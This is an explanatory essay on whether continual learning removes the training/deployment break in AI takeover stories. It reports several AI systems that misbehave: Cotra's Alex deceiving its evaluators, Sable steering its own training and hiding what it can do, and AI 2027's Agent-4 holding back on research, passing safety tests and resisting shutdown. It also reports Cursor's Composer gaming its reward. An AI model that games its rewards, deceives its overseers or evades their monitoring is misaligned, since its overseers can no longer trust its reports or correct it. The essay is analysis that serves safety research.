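# Do continual learning and broad pretraining remove the break between training and deployment in AI takeover stories?

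## What separates training from deployment?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against their developers' wishes. Developers train a system before they deploy it, and many accounts of how a takeover could happen depend on the fact that the situations it meets in deployment can differ from those in training. In these accounts, an AI behaves well throughout training because it has learned a goal that happens to produce good behaviour there. Later it has more power and faces choices that its training never covered, and pursuing the same goal leads to harm.

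Some models can keep learning while people use them, and training before deployment now covers much of what humans have written. These changes might close the gap between training and deployment. The gap might also open in many small steps, or the AI's actions might create new conditions faster than retraining could keep up.

### From raw text to a working model

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and continues it. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which are adjusted automatically during training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is an unusually complete record of this process. It covers six models, the largest with about 379 billion weights, and comes with saved copies of the weights from every stage.

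The team first pretrained that model on 15.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. At every step the model predicted the next token, and the training software slightly adjusted the weights to make the correct token more likely. Pretraining gave the model most of its knowledge and used most of the computing power. The team then continued this training on 1.9 trillion tokens of more selective material, including much longer documents and records of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks.

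Post-training covers the later stages, which shape how a pretrained model acts. Here the team trained five copies by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a checking program scores the result, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each copy specialised in an area such as search or scientific reasoning, and practised in settings such as closed-off computer environments, search engines and conversations with simulated users. The team merged the five sets of weights into one model, looked for remaining weaknesses, such as trouble with unfamiliar agent software, and fixed them by training the model on demonstrations. Post-training took about 13 days of running time. After a safety check, the model was ready for deployment, which means use for real work inside or outside the organisation that made it.

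Developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it, and then deploy it, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). Because the weights are frozen, testers examine the same model that users later receive. A version with fixed weights is called a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company does not change the weights behind an existing model name and releases each update under a new one. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists four replacements of the snapshot behind its "chat-latest" label between June and November 2026. A snapshot's weights do not change as people use it, though developers may train its successor on data from that use.

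In continual learning, experience during use changes a model in a lasting way. The change can be in a stored memory that the model consults or in its weights. In online training, developers repeatedly update the weights on recent data from deployment. A person can delete a harmful document from a memory, but as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

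### Distribution shift and proxy goals

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it now meets. A situation is out of distribution when it is unlike anything the training data covered. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) shows what can go wrong in CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earns points. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the enemies and ran to the right-hand end, but it generally ignored the coin.

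"Move right" was a proxy goal, one that matched the intended goal in training but can lead to different behavior elsewhere. The scoring was correct, since the agent never earned anything for reaching the wall. But the training levels gave the agent no way to tell the two goals apart, and moving right appears to have been easier to learn. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. A little variety does not always help this much. In a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, the researchers let the cheese appear in a gradually larger area around the corner, and the agent kept using the corner as its guide until that area was quite large.

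### The simple argument and its exceptions

Cases like CoinRun suggest that if a model behaves badly after release, it must have encountered something its training did not contain, since developers would not normally release a model they had seen behave badly. This argument is useful because it draws attention to what changed, but it has exceptions.

The clearest difference is scale. Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). If each conversation has the same small probability *p* of a failure, the chance of at least one failure in *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give the example of a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations.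 A test of 1 million conversations has roughly a 10% chance of showing it even once, whereas a billion conversations of the same kind will produce about 100 cases. Developers can anticipate some of these failures by sampling many answers to each test query and measuring how often a harmful one comes up. Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to estimate the worst risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

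Other failures exist before release, but developers don't look for them or release the model despite seeing them. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI found that auditing the model's answers to ordinary past conversations would have exposed this behavior before launch. Flawed scoring also causes such failures, because a model rewarded for bad answers in training learns to give them and keeps doing so after release.

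Anthropic notes that a model snapshot with unchanged weights can behave slightly differently after updates to request routing, safety filters or the software that picks each word. Agents that would each be safe alone can also do harm together. Under online training, a model may misbehave even in a familiar situation because its weights have changed.

A model that can tell a test from real use fits the argument, though awkwardly. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own work into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from every group of conventional tests as tests, against about 5% of real conversations. This does not show that GPT-5.2 behaved worse when it thought a conversation was real. But if a model behaved well only under observation, deployment would differ from training because it was not a test, and testing the model on a wider range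 of topics would not reproduce that difference.

### Four properties under one name

The AI safety researcher Erik Jenner has argued that "training versus deployment" combines several properties that can occur separately. In the usual picture of training, the weights change, mistakes have minor consequences, the system is sandboxed (its actions have no effect on the outside world), and its inputs come from a fixed collection. In the usual picture of deployment, all of these are reversed. For each property, the last column of the table gives a case where only that property differs from the usual picture.

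| Property | Usual in training | Usual in deployment | A case where only this property differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the weights change? | Yes | No | A released coding assistant updates its weights when users accept or reject its suggestions |
| Are mistakes cheap? | Yes | No | A robot that is learning a fixed set of tasks in a closed laboratory can break its own expensive arm |
| Is the system sandboxed? | Yes | No | A model in training answers a fixed list of questions by searching the live web, much as OpenAI's WebGPT did |
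| Are the inputs fixed? | Yes | No, they drift | An agent in a simulation grows more skilled and reaches places that it could not reach before |

Most arguments about takeover need only one or two of these properties. A story about an AI that waits to act until it can affect the real world depends on training being sandboxed. A story about a proxy goal depends on the AI meeting new inputs, and it would work just as well if those inputs arrived halfway through training. Jenner advises naming the property that an argument relies on.

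Jenner thought the two-phase picture of training followed by deployment was a good approximation when he wrote, but expected more exceptions as companies began to use unfinished models for important work and to train them on real-world tasks. He also suspected that the most important change for safety occurs when the AI becomes clever enough to form plans it had not considered before. Much of that change could happen during training. One reader replied that the separation is worth preserving, and that developers should add a separate test stage with frozen weights, a secure sandbox and deliberately unfamiliar inputs. Jenner largely agreed with the aim but doubted that anyone could sandbox a sufficiently powerful system.

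### Comparing rates

Once training and deployment are no longer cleanly separate phases, it makes little sense to ask whether the distribution shifts between them. Jenner proposes comparing how fast the distribution shifts with how fast developers update the weights and how fast people oversee what the system does.

Suppose that each week 1% of an assistant's familiar work is replaced by kinds of work its training did not cover. If developers retrain it weekly on the latest work, no more than about 1% of its tasks are unfamiliar at any time. If they retrain it once a year, the share climbs to about 40% before the next update. For small shares, the unfamiliar part is roughly the rate of shift multiplied by the retraining delay, which is the time between an event and the first model trained on it. The delay can also be counted in decisions, so a system that makes a million decisions a day makes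 a million during a one-day delay. Oversight has a separate delay, since a person or a monitoring program may stop an action within minutes even when the next version of the model is months away.

Lee and Zrnic (2026) proved a result of this kind in *Partially Performative Prediction* for a learner that repeatedly refits itself to the latest data. The learner's accumulated excess error stays small if the best available model changes slowly, but can become large if that model changes quickly and unpredictably. The proof assumes an error measure with a single lowest point, which large neural networks do not have, so the result supports the comparison as a way of thinking but does not predict how a language model will behave.

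Some evidence suggests that the shift is slow for ordinary chat. Williams and colleagues used conversations from the deployment of GPT-5.2 to predict how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave. Several predictions were badly off, one by a factor of 21, but most of the large errors came from technical differences between the simulation and the real service. Without those differences, the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 because of changes in what users wrote. Public conversations from 2023 and 2024 were still informative, giving predictions that were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent conversations. These figures cover a filtered part of ChatGPT's traffic, and the researchers warn against treating them as evidence about models that gain new ways to act.

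An average rate can also mislead, because a shift may come in a single jump and the model may make a serious mistake before it is retrained. Fast updates help only if the new data contain evidence of what the model did wrong.

### Outside shifts and self-made shifts

The speed of a shift depends on its cause. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of models that influence what they predict, separates changes that arise outside a deployed model from changes caused by its use. An ageing population is an outside shift for a hospital's prediction model, because the population would age whether or not the hospital used the model. A self-made shift is caused by the AI's own actions or discoveries.

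*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) draws the same distinction with examples from driving. A program that learned to predict crashes from summer data faces an external shift when it snows. A program that warns drivers of an imminent collision causes its own shift, because the drivers brake and the predicted crashes don't happen. Its designers want this shift, and self-caused shifts are often harmless or good. But a news recommender can improve its score by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict, which its designers probably don't want.

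Most real shifts are mixtures. Lee and Zrnic write the data that a model θ meets at time *t* as

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) D(θ) + α_t P_t

Here D(θ) is the data that the world produces in response to the model, P_t is the data that come from outside causes, and α_t is the outside share, a number between 0 and 1. The model has no effect on its data when α_t is 1, and every change in the data is a response to the model when α_t is 0.

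Outside shifts happen at their own speed, which developers can try to match by updating the AI more often, but the speed of a shift the AI causes itself depends partly on how capable it is and how much it does. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues, on theoretical grounds rather than from measurements, that people, institutions and other programs adapt to a capable system once it is in use, so stronger systems may cause larger shifts. If so, a retraining schedule that kept up with a weak model might fall behind a strong one. Discoveries have a similar effect, because an AI that finds a new technique gains choices it never had in training, as humans did long after evolution had shaped them.

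*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a small world in which an agent's own actions caused the whole shift in its conditions. The agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. It never stopped learning, the researchers never reset its world, and there was no separate deployment. At first it moved at random, rarely chopped anything, and usually had about ten trees around it, so getting better at chopping always increased its reward. As it improved, it cut down nearly all the trees in most copies of the world, then went through a long period with almost no reward before it learned to leave trees standing when they were scarce. It could recover because a few trees always grew back. In other runs, the researchers set the regrowth rate of an empty world to zero, and the agent drove the trees extinct, after which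 no further learning could bring them back.

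## Do takeover stories need a sharp break?

The tree-cutting agent never left training, but its own success destroyed the conditions it had learned in. Many takeover stories don't need a separate deployment phase either. Whether a story needs one depends on what changes at its decisive moment. The weights may freeze, the AI's inputs may change, the AI may become much more capable, or it may get its first realistic chance to seize power. Continual learning removes the freeze, and frequent retraining makes new inputs familiar sooner. Neither prevents a jump in ability or an opportunity to take control, and the best-known stories mostly depend on those.

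### From safe conditions to dangerous ones

*AGI Ruin* (2022), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists reasons to expect that AI far smarter than people would kill everyone. Several concern what he calls the distributional leap. Developers cannot use reinforcement learning on actions that would kill the people scoring them. They therefore have to train the AI while it is too weak for its mistakes to be lethal, and its good behaviour must then carry over to dangerous conditions that training never included.

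This argument relies on a change in what the AI can do, not on frozen weights. A more intelligent system has options that a weaker one lacked, and some problems may not exist until it has them. One example is an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. Yudkowsky reasons that if this problem appears at about the average point, around half of the problems of superintelligence will first appear after it, when good behaviour is no longer reassuring. A clear opportunity to overpower the developers might appear only in fully dangerous conditions. Developers could stage such an opportunity in a toy setting and train the AI not to take it, but he expects that training to fail in a far more intelligent system. He also thinks abilities are likely to grow in fast bursts, causing many safeguards to fail at about the same time.

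Continual learning would weaken part of this argument. If abilities grew slowly and developers retrained often, they could encounter many of the new problems one at a time. But retraining could not prepare the AI for its first real opportunity to seize power, and developers might get no second chance. The least convincing part of the argument is its division of conditions into safe and lethal. An AI can do serious damage without killing everyone, and developers can learn from that damage. Yudkowsky accepts that they will learn from weaker systems but doubts that the lessons will apply to much stronger ones. He supports this doubt with reasoning and an analogy to human evolution, not with measurements of AI systems.

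### The sharp left turn

An AI is aligned when it pursues the goals its developers intended. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares predicted that at some point an AI's abilities will start to work in situations far outside its training, but its alignment will not. He called this a "sharp left turn".

Soares, who also works at MIRI, illustrates it with a fictional team called OpenMind. The team trains its systems in many video games and simulations, where the systems learn to pursue objectives described in plain English. They let certain characters remove them from a game, avoid stripping the landscape bare in Minecraft, and answer moral questions well. The team concludes that alignment is easy. Then one system becomes general enough to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. The thinking skills it learned in training still work in those fields, but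 its willingness to be shut down does not last, because being shut down would interfere with almost any goal.

Soares argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, and that those lessons hold everywhere, but that nothing comparable pulls an AI's goals towards the ones its developers want. An AI that thinks better will also notice when a constraint gets in its way.

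*Sharp Left Turn*, a short reference entry on the discussion site LessWrong, defines the turn as something that happens while an AI trains, so it does not have to wait for deployment. Soares means that the AI gains the kind of general intelligence that humans have and chimpanzees lack, which does not require it to redesign itself. Removing the boundary between training and deployment therefore leaves his story mostly intact. If the turn took months, developers could retrain the AI many times during it, but this would help only if their methods still worked on the more capable system.

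Other writers claim the opposite, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. Steven Byrnes reviewed both positions in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025) and traced part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much AI will work by itself and how much people will supervise it. He ended up mostly pessimistic. His distinction matters for continual learning, which covers both an AI that learns from its own discoveries without review and one that developers retrain on data they have checked. The second gives people many more chances to notice a change in the AI's goals.

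Soares admits that his prediction is awkward to test. He does not count good answers to moral questions as evidence against it, and he expects little further warning before the turn. He says he might change his mind if AI passed certain thresholds of ability, which he does not specify, without the turn happening.

### An AI that learns to please its evaluators

In Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), the problem starts during training. She imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex on many kinds of difficult tasks, using scores from people and from automatic checks. Alex realizes that it is a model in training and that people are scoring it. It learns to do whatever earns a high score, including misleading its evaluators when they are unlikely to notice. Cotra calls this "playing the training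 game".

The CoinRun agent did what its developers wanted until they moved the coin. Alex already does things during training that its developers at Magma would not want, but they cannot see all of them. Deployment mainly changes how much control people have. While Magma can check Alex's work and correct it, behaving well is usually the best way to earn a high score. As copies of Alex take over more research and people understand less of it, taking control becomes a better strategy.

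More varied training helped in CoinRun. Cold Takes' *Appendices* to the essay discuss a similar experiment, in which an agent learned to collect yellow objects because every gem in its training was yellow. Gems of many colours would probably have taught it to look for gems. Cotra doubts variety would work as well on Alex, because a model that understands its situation will not forget it when the tasks become more diverse. Such a model could look for clues about who will evaluate it and whether the task is a trick. Variety could even make things worse by giving Alex practice at working out how to score well in unfamiliar situations.

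She replies similarly to the suggestion that Magma use better-informed evaluators. They would catch some deceptions, but Magma can only hire the best evaluators that exist, and Alex could behave as though those people were always watching. If Magma set traps by giving Alex fake opportunities to tamper with its scores, Alex would probably tamper less often when the opportunity was real, though its goal might still be a high score.

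Continual learning would therefore do little to weaken this story. Updates based on the same kind of feedback would keep rewarding the same strategy. But the story depends on Alex acquiring the motive as well as the understanding, and there is better evidence for the understanding. For example, GPT-5.2 could usually tell tests from real conversations, but that does not show that it was trying to maximise a score. Cotra wrote in 2022 that existing models understood too little for simple experiments to change her mind much. She said she would be more reassured if researchers could repeatedly predict cases where a model does not use an ability it has, even though training rewards it for doing so.

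### The Sable scenario

Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) includes a story about Sable, an AI with long-term memory. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares the story with the group's own video version and quotes the story's main steps. A company called Galvanic runs Sable on 200,000 specialised chips for sixteen hours and gives it a set of mathematics problems. Sable performs better with more chips. It reasons mostly in long lists of numbers instead of English, and its parts share what they learn as they work.

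Galvanic has trained Sable not to escape and has tested its safeguards on earlier models. But during the run, Sable learns so much about how to think that its thoughts change, much as scientific ideas differ from folk beliefs. An alarm meant to detect dangerous thoughts does not go off. Sable knows that Galvanic will use its answers to update its weights the next day. It repeats the thoughts it wants later versions to have, so that the update will strengthen them as part of a successful solution.

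This sequence doesn't require Galvanic to freeze the weights or release Sable. The decisive change, in how Sable thinks, happens within a single run. The next training update then helps make that change permanent. More frequent updates would give Sable more opportunities to do this, unless Galvanic could detect what it was doing.

Sable could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, but chooses not to because a proof would attract attention. So Galvanic cannot tell from Sable's answers how capable Sable has become.

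AI in Context's video removes several of Sable's unusual features. Its version reasons in ordinary text, runs as many separate copies and deliberately retrains itself. AI in Context says it wanted to simplify the plot and stay closer to existing systems, and that a dangerous situation may not require a major change in how AI is built.

### Is Sable's leap justified?

Some critics of the book accept that Sable would be dangerous but say the story doesn't justify its sudden success. In the story, Sable learns to steer its own training, which none of its predecessors is known to have done, and monitoring tools can no longer read its thoughts. Critics object that the book describes safeguards as shallow and the AI's abilities as deep, and that this wording settles the outcome in advance. They also ask why technical skill, long-term planning and a desire for power should all develop together,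 and why every copy of Sable should cooperate throughout the takeover.

One defender of the book replied that Sable is less of a break with the past than this suggests. In the book, thoughts about avoiding retraining had appeared in models since 2024, and Galvanic's engineers designed Sable to reason in numbers. Sable's greater capability lets it succeed where earlier systems failed. The defender accepted that Sable's ability to deliberately steer its own training appears to be new, but argued that safeguards must fail at some level of intelligence, even if AI reaches that level gradually.

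Tallinn and Yudkowsky discussed a similar idea using the image of a slide that leads to an edge and then a fall. In this picture, progress can be gradual for a long time and still end in a sudden loss of control, without an abrupt cause. The image does not establish that there is an edge or how far away it is.

The two sides also disagree about what past failures show. The critics think companies could have fixed many kinds of bad behaviour but gave them a low priority. Others point to models that cheated on programming tasks, which developers knew about before release but could not fix quickly enough. Slow progress gives developers more of these cases to learn from, but it will not help much if they never work on the problems that only stronger systems have.

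### AI 2027 and training that never ends

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a takeover story that already includes online training. A fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its AI research. In January 2027 it has a model called Agent-2, designed never to finish training. Agent-2 practises on a growing collection of games, programming problems and research tasks. Every day OpenBrain updates the weights using data that the previous day's version produced. By March, three large data centres full of Agent-2 copies are producing training data and two more are updating the weights.

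Agent-2 is mostly aligned, although it tends to flatter people and repeat the company's views. Its successors, Agent-3 and Agent-4, are worse. An appendix describes one way that this could happen:

1. Pretraining produces a harmless model. It can imitate many kinds of author but has no settled identity of its own.
2. OpenBrain trains the model to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and this works.
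3. OpenBrain trains Agent-3 to complete long tasks. Strict honesty sometimes lowers its score, so its idea of honesty gradually loosens to allow convenient wording and, when a task requires it, lies.
4. Agent-3 also learns to gather information and resources and to impress people. At first it does so in order to be helpful. Working out the connection every time takes effort, so training gradually removes that step, and gathering resources becomes a goal in itself.

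The goals change during training, rather than being there all along until new inputs suddenly reveal them. Daily updates do not correct the goals because the scores help cause the change. OpenBrain can check Agent-3's honesty on well-defined machine learning tasks, and the training works there. On other questions, it cannot distinguish an honest answer from one that only looks honest. Agent-3 invents data less often as training continues, but the researchers do not know whether it has become more honest or better at lying.

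Agent-4 begins as a copy of Agent-3. OpenBrain gives it a huge amount of online training, mostly to teach it new skills, and uses copies of Agent-3 and Agent-4 to judge its work and conduct. Agent-3 understands less and less of what Agent-4 does, while Agent-4 knows how to look good to Agent-3. By September 2027 there are 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. They want to continue their research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down, and they know that OpenBrain wants something else.

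Agent-4 keeps doing most of its work properly, partly because OpenBrain would notice bad work and train it away. Constant training thus keeps Agent-4 useful without changing its goals. Some difference between training and deployment also remains, because OpenBrain's safety tests are shorter and simpler than Agent-4's daily work. Agent-4 recognises the tests and behaves well during them, so this difference hides its goals, although it did not create them.

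OpenBrain nearly discovers the problem. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies become better at some alignment research, which suggests that Agent-4 has been holding back. Tools that monitor its internal activity also raise alarms, though they are known to give false ones. In October, with a Chinese competitor only two months behind, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs, and Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4. In an alternative ending, the company slows down and switches to a safer method.

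In AI 2027, Agent-4 never escapes from OpenBrain. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explained why in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Outside the company, Agent-4 would have much less computing power, and people might notice it and unite against it. By staying, it can influence the company's decisions and later the government's. People lose control long before they see a takeover. Lifland places the point of no return in late 2027, but the AIs do not kill most people until 2030, when robot factories have made human workers unnecessary.

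The scenario shows that a takeover story can include daily retraining without contradicting itself, but it is not evidence that training would turn out this way. Lifland said the team worked out the AI's goals at a whiteboard and gave the particular goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. He also said he was generally confused about how likely alignment is to succeed. The weakest part of the story may be its assumption that OpenBrain's scoring cannot reliably reward honesty on difficult questions. If it could, daily updates might correct Agent-3's goals before Agent-4 existed.

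### When learning during use causes the problem

Herd (2025) pointed out in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* that AI agents with lasting memories could acquire beliefs that change what they pursue. An agent might remember which folder a report belongs in, but it might also remember ways to hide its actions, or conclude that AI agents are a kind of person and act on that belief from then on.

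Replying to a reader called plex in the comments on that post, Herd considered online learning crucial to the alignment failure in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, but not important in *AI 2027*, where the AI is misaligned to begin with. This fits Agent-3, whose goals go wrong while it is learning to complete long tasks. It fits Agent-4 less well, because Agent-4 inherits Agent-3's faults but starts working against OpenBrain only after its own online training has changed its goals further.

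Herd also observed that the developers in both scenarios make little effort to give their AI good goals. More thought early on might have solved the problem fairly easily, or solving it might have been practically impossible. Herd did not think the abstract arguments could settle which.

Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* describes a clearer case, in which an AI is aligned when a deployment begins and later starts to scheme consistently because of what it has added to its long-term memory. This story depends on the AI learning during use, so fixed weights and an empty memory at the start of each task would prevent it.

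### Control lost without a single break

Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways of losing control, and one of them has no decisive moment. In that one, AI makes people much better at achieving whatever they can measure. The police can reduce reported crime more easily than they can prevent crime, and a company can increase its profits without serving its customers well. As AI systems become more effective, the measurements and the real aims move further apart. People get richer for a while and disagree about whether anything is wrong. Eventually they can no longer understand or redirect the systems that run society.

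Frequent retraining does not interrupt this process, and may speed it up if developers train each new version to improve the same measurements. To stop it, developers would have to notice that the measurements were failing and find better ones. Christiano expects this to become harder as more decisions depend on AI.

His other account does involve a break. Some AI systems learn to seek influence because it helps them perform well in training. They remain useful until a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack disrupts the world. A few systems then fail, their failures put others in unfamiliar conditions, and the damage spreads too fast for people to stop. Retraining could prepare the systems for some of these conditions, but it might be too slow once the failures begin.

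Richard Ngo's *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (2022) falls between a gradual story and a sudden one. Ngo divides the development of dangerous goals into three phases and expects each to bring new behaviour, but he draws no sharp boundaries between the phases. Developers could therefore face new problems without a clear moment to look for them.

The table starts with the stories that would lose the most plausibility if training continued throughout deployment and ends with those that would lose none or gain some.

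| Story | What changes at the decisive moment | Would it be weaker without the boundary? |
|---|---|---|
| A proxy goal like the one in CoinRun | The inputs change while the weights stay fixed | Much weaker, if developers notice the mistakes and can still correct them |
| Christiano's spreading failures | A shock puts many AI systems in unfamiliar conditions | Partly, because retraining could prepare systems for some shocks |
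| *AGI Ruin*, from MIRI | Lethal actions and a takeover become possible | Partly, because developers could meet some problems earlier, but not the first real chance of a takeover |
| The sharp left turn described by Soares | The AI becomes much more capable | Slightly, if the change is slow enough for retraining to help |
| Alex, described by Cotra | People lose the ability to check and control the AI | Hardly, because the same feedback rewards the same strategy |
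| Christiano's failing measurements | Nothing changes suddenly | Hardly, because retraining pursues the same measurements |
| *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues | Agent-4 outgrows its overseers, and a committee keeps it in use | No, because the story already includes online training |
| Sable, as quoted by AI in Context | The AI develops new ways of thinking during one run | No, and frequent updates could help it preserve them |
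| Changes through memory, described by Herd and Redwood Research | Experience during use changes what the AI pursues | No, because the story depends on learning during deployment |

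## How much of the separation is left in 2026?

OpenBrain, the fictional company in *AI 2027*, updates its most important model every day. Real developers of the most capable models still mostly release fixed snapshots. But what happens during use can now influence a model in several ways, and some models have affected the outside world while still in training.

| Route | What changes | How often | Who checks it | What people can undo |
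|---|---|---|---|---|
| New snapshots | The weights, all at once | Every few weeks or months | The developer and sometimes outside testers, before release | The developer can go back to an older snapshot |
| Text memory | Notes that the model reads | During or after any session | Often only the user | Anyone with access can delete a note |
| Weight updates from live use | The weights, in small steps | As often as every five hours | Automatic tests, before each update goes live | The developer can restore older weights but loses everything learned since |
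| Training with outside access | The weights, and any outside system the model reaches | Throughout a training run | Monitoring software and security staff | The developer can discard the model but not its effects on others |

### Frequent snapshots

A new snapshot is often an old model with more training. Cursor, which makes a code editor, built its coding model Composer 2.5 from the same saved weights as Composer 2. Those weights came from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor then added harder reinforcement learning tasks and worked on how the model communicates. OpenAI has been replacing the snapshot behind "chat-latest" roughly every six weeks.

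This pace leaves some time for checks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models it releases and some that only its staff use. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI reviews its report on each model at least every six months and revises it if further post-training changes what the model can do.

Frequent retraining does not give a model a memory of its own work. In *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, the blogger nathom imagines Anthropic collecting successful sessions from its coding agent, Claude Code, and training a new version on them every month. The agent would get better at programming in general. But its knowledge of its current job would exist only in a session's temporary working memory, so it could still start each morning without knowing what it did the day before. This is why nathom thinks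 monthly retraining would not let AI fully take over people's jobs.

### Memory stored as text

Written notes fill part of that gap. At the start of a session, Claude Code can read a file called CLAUDE.md, in which a user or the agent itself has recorded how a project works. Other files hold instructions for particular tasks, and chatbots keep notes on a user's preferences. A new note can take effect immediately, without training.

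People can read, correct and delete these notes. However, a developer usually tests a snapshot of the model before it has built up months of notes from a particular workplace. If the notes change how the model acts, often only the user can see why. Notes are also limited in practice because the model has to find the right one at the right time, and current models cope badly with many facts that depend on one another. Some experimental systems store memories as lists of numbers, which people can delete but not read.

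Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) argue in *RADE* that people use "continual learning" for several needs with different timescales. An assistant should remember a user's preference tomorrow, follow a changed policy next week and keep the skills its developers tested last month. Changing the weights is a poor way to meet all three needs. If a supplier often changes its return policy, for example, the assistant can look up the policy document, and a person can check which document it used. The document may still be out of date, or an attacker may have tampered with it. The paper offers a framework for designing such systems but does not compare them experimentally.

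### Composer's five-hour updates

Cursor also changes weights directly. In March 2026 it described a process it calls real-time RL, which can produce a new version of Composer every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain the steps:

1. Cursor gives users the current version and records how they respond to its work.
2. Its software collects billions of tokens from these interactions and converts the responses into rewards.
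3. Reinforcement learning on these rewards adjusts all the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version through automatic tests, including its own coding benchmark, to look for any serious loss of ability.
5. If the results are good, the new version replaces the old one and the process starts again.

The cycle is short because feedback on a model's behaviour is most useful for training that same model. After several updates, the feedback would describe an older version. Training on old data is harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

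Cursor adopted this method because its simulations were imperfect. It can copy a programmer's computer quite accurately, but imitating the programmer is much harder. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, the Cursor researcher Federico Cassano also says that a model can sometimes detect that its environment is fake. Training on real use avoids both problems.

The measured gains were modest. When Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent dissatisfied replies 3.13% less often. Responses also came 10.3% faster.

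Composer also found two ways to raise its reward without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, because it then received no penalty. Cursor began counting invalid requests as failures. Later, Composer learned to ask the user a question instead of making a risky edit, since it could not lose reward for code it had not written. This would have sharply reduced the number of edits it made, but Cursor noticed the trend and changed the reward.

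Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use, because users complain when their work does not get done, whereas in a simulation a cheating model just gets a higher score. That is a fair point about failures that users notice. But in both of these cases, more training on the same reward would have made the problem worse, and it was Cursor's engineers who corrected it. Composer also usually gets its feedback within an hour, so if a user accepts code with a hidden flaw that causes trouble months later, the model has already received its reward.

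### Why most models stay fixed between releases

Coding gives Cursor quick and fairly clear feedback. In many other kinds of work, it is hard to tell which parts of an experience a model should learn from, and training on all of it can damage skills the model already has.

This damage happens because many skills depend on the same weights. Suppose that training takes a small step of size η to reduce the error on new data, L_new. The error on an older skill, L_old, then changes by approximately

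ΔL_old ≈ −η ∇L_old · ∇L_new

Each ∇ is the direction of change in the weights that would increase that error fastest. If the two directions roughly agree, their product is positive and the old skill improves along with the new one, but if they conflict, the product is negative and the old skill gets worse. The update doesn't depend on L_old, so the old skill can keep getting worse over many steps. Researchers call a severe decline of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

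Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old data into each update, which takes more computing power, or by limiting which weights change. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues tested the second approach in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), using a model in which some of the weights form a large bank of memory slots. They updated only the slots that new facts activated much more than ordinary text did. After the model had learned the facts, its score on a separate set of general-knowledge questions fell by 11%. The score fell by 89% when they taught it the same facts by updating all the weights, and by 71% when they used LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights. However, learning a set of facts is much simpler than learning from months of varied work.

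Networks can also gradually lose the ability to learn. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of image apart. Its accuracy fell from about 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, no better than a far simpler model. They largely prevented the decline by continually resetting a few of the network's least useful units. Their networks were small compared with language models, so the result doesn't show how quickly the problem would affect a frontier model.

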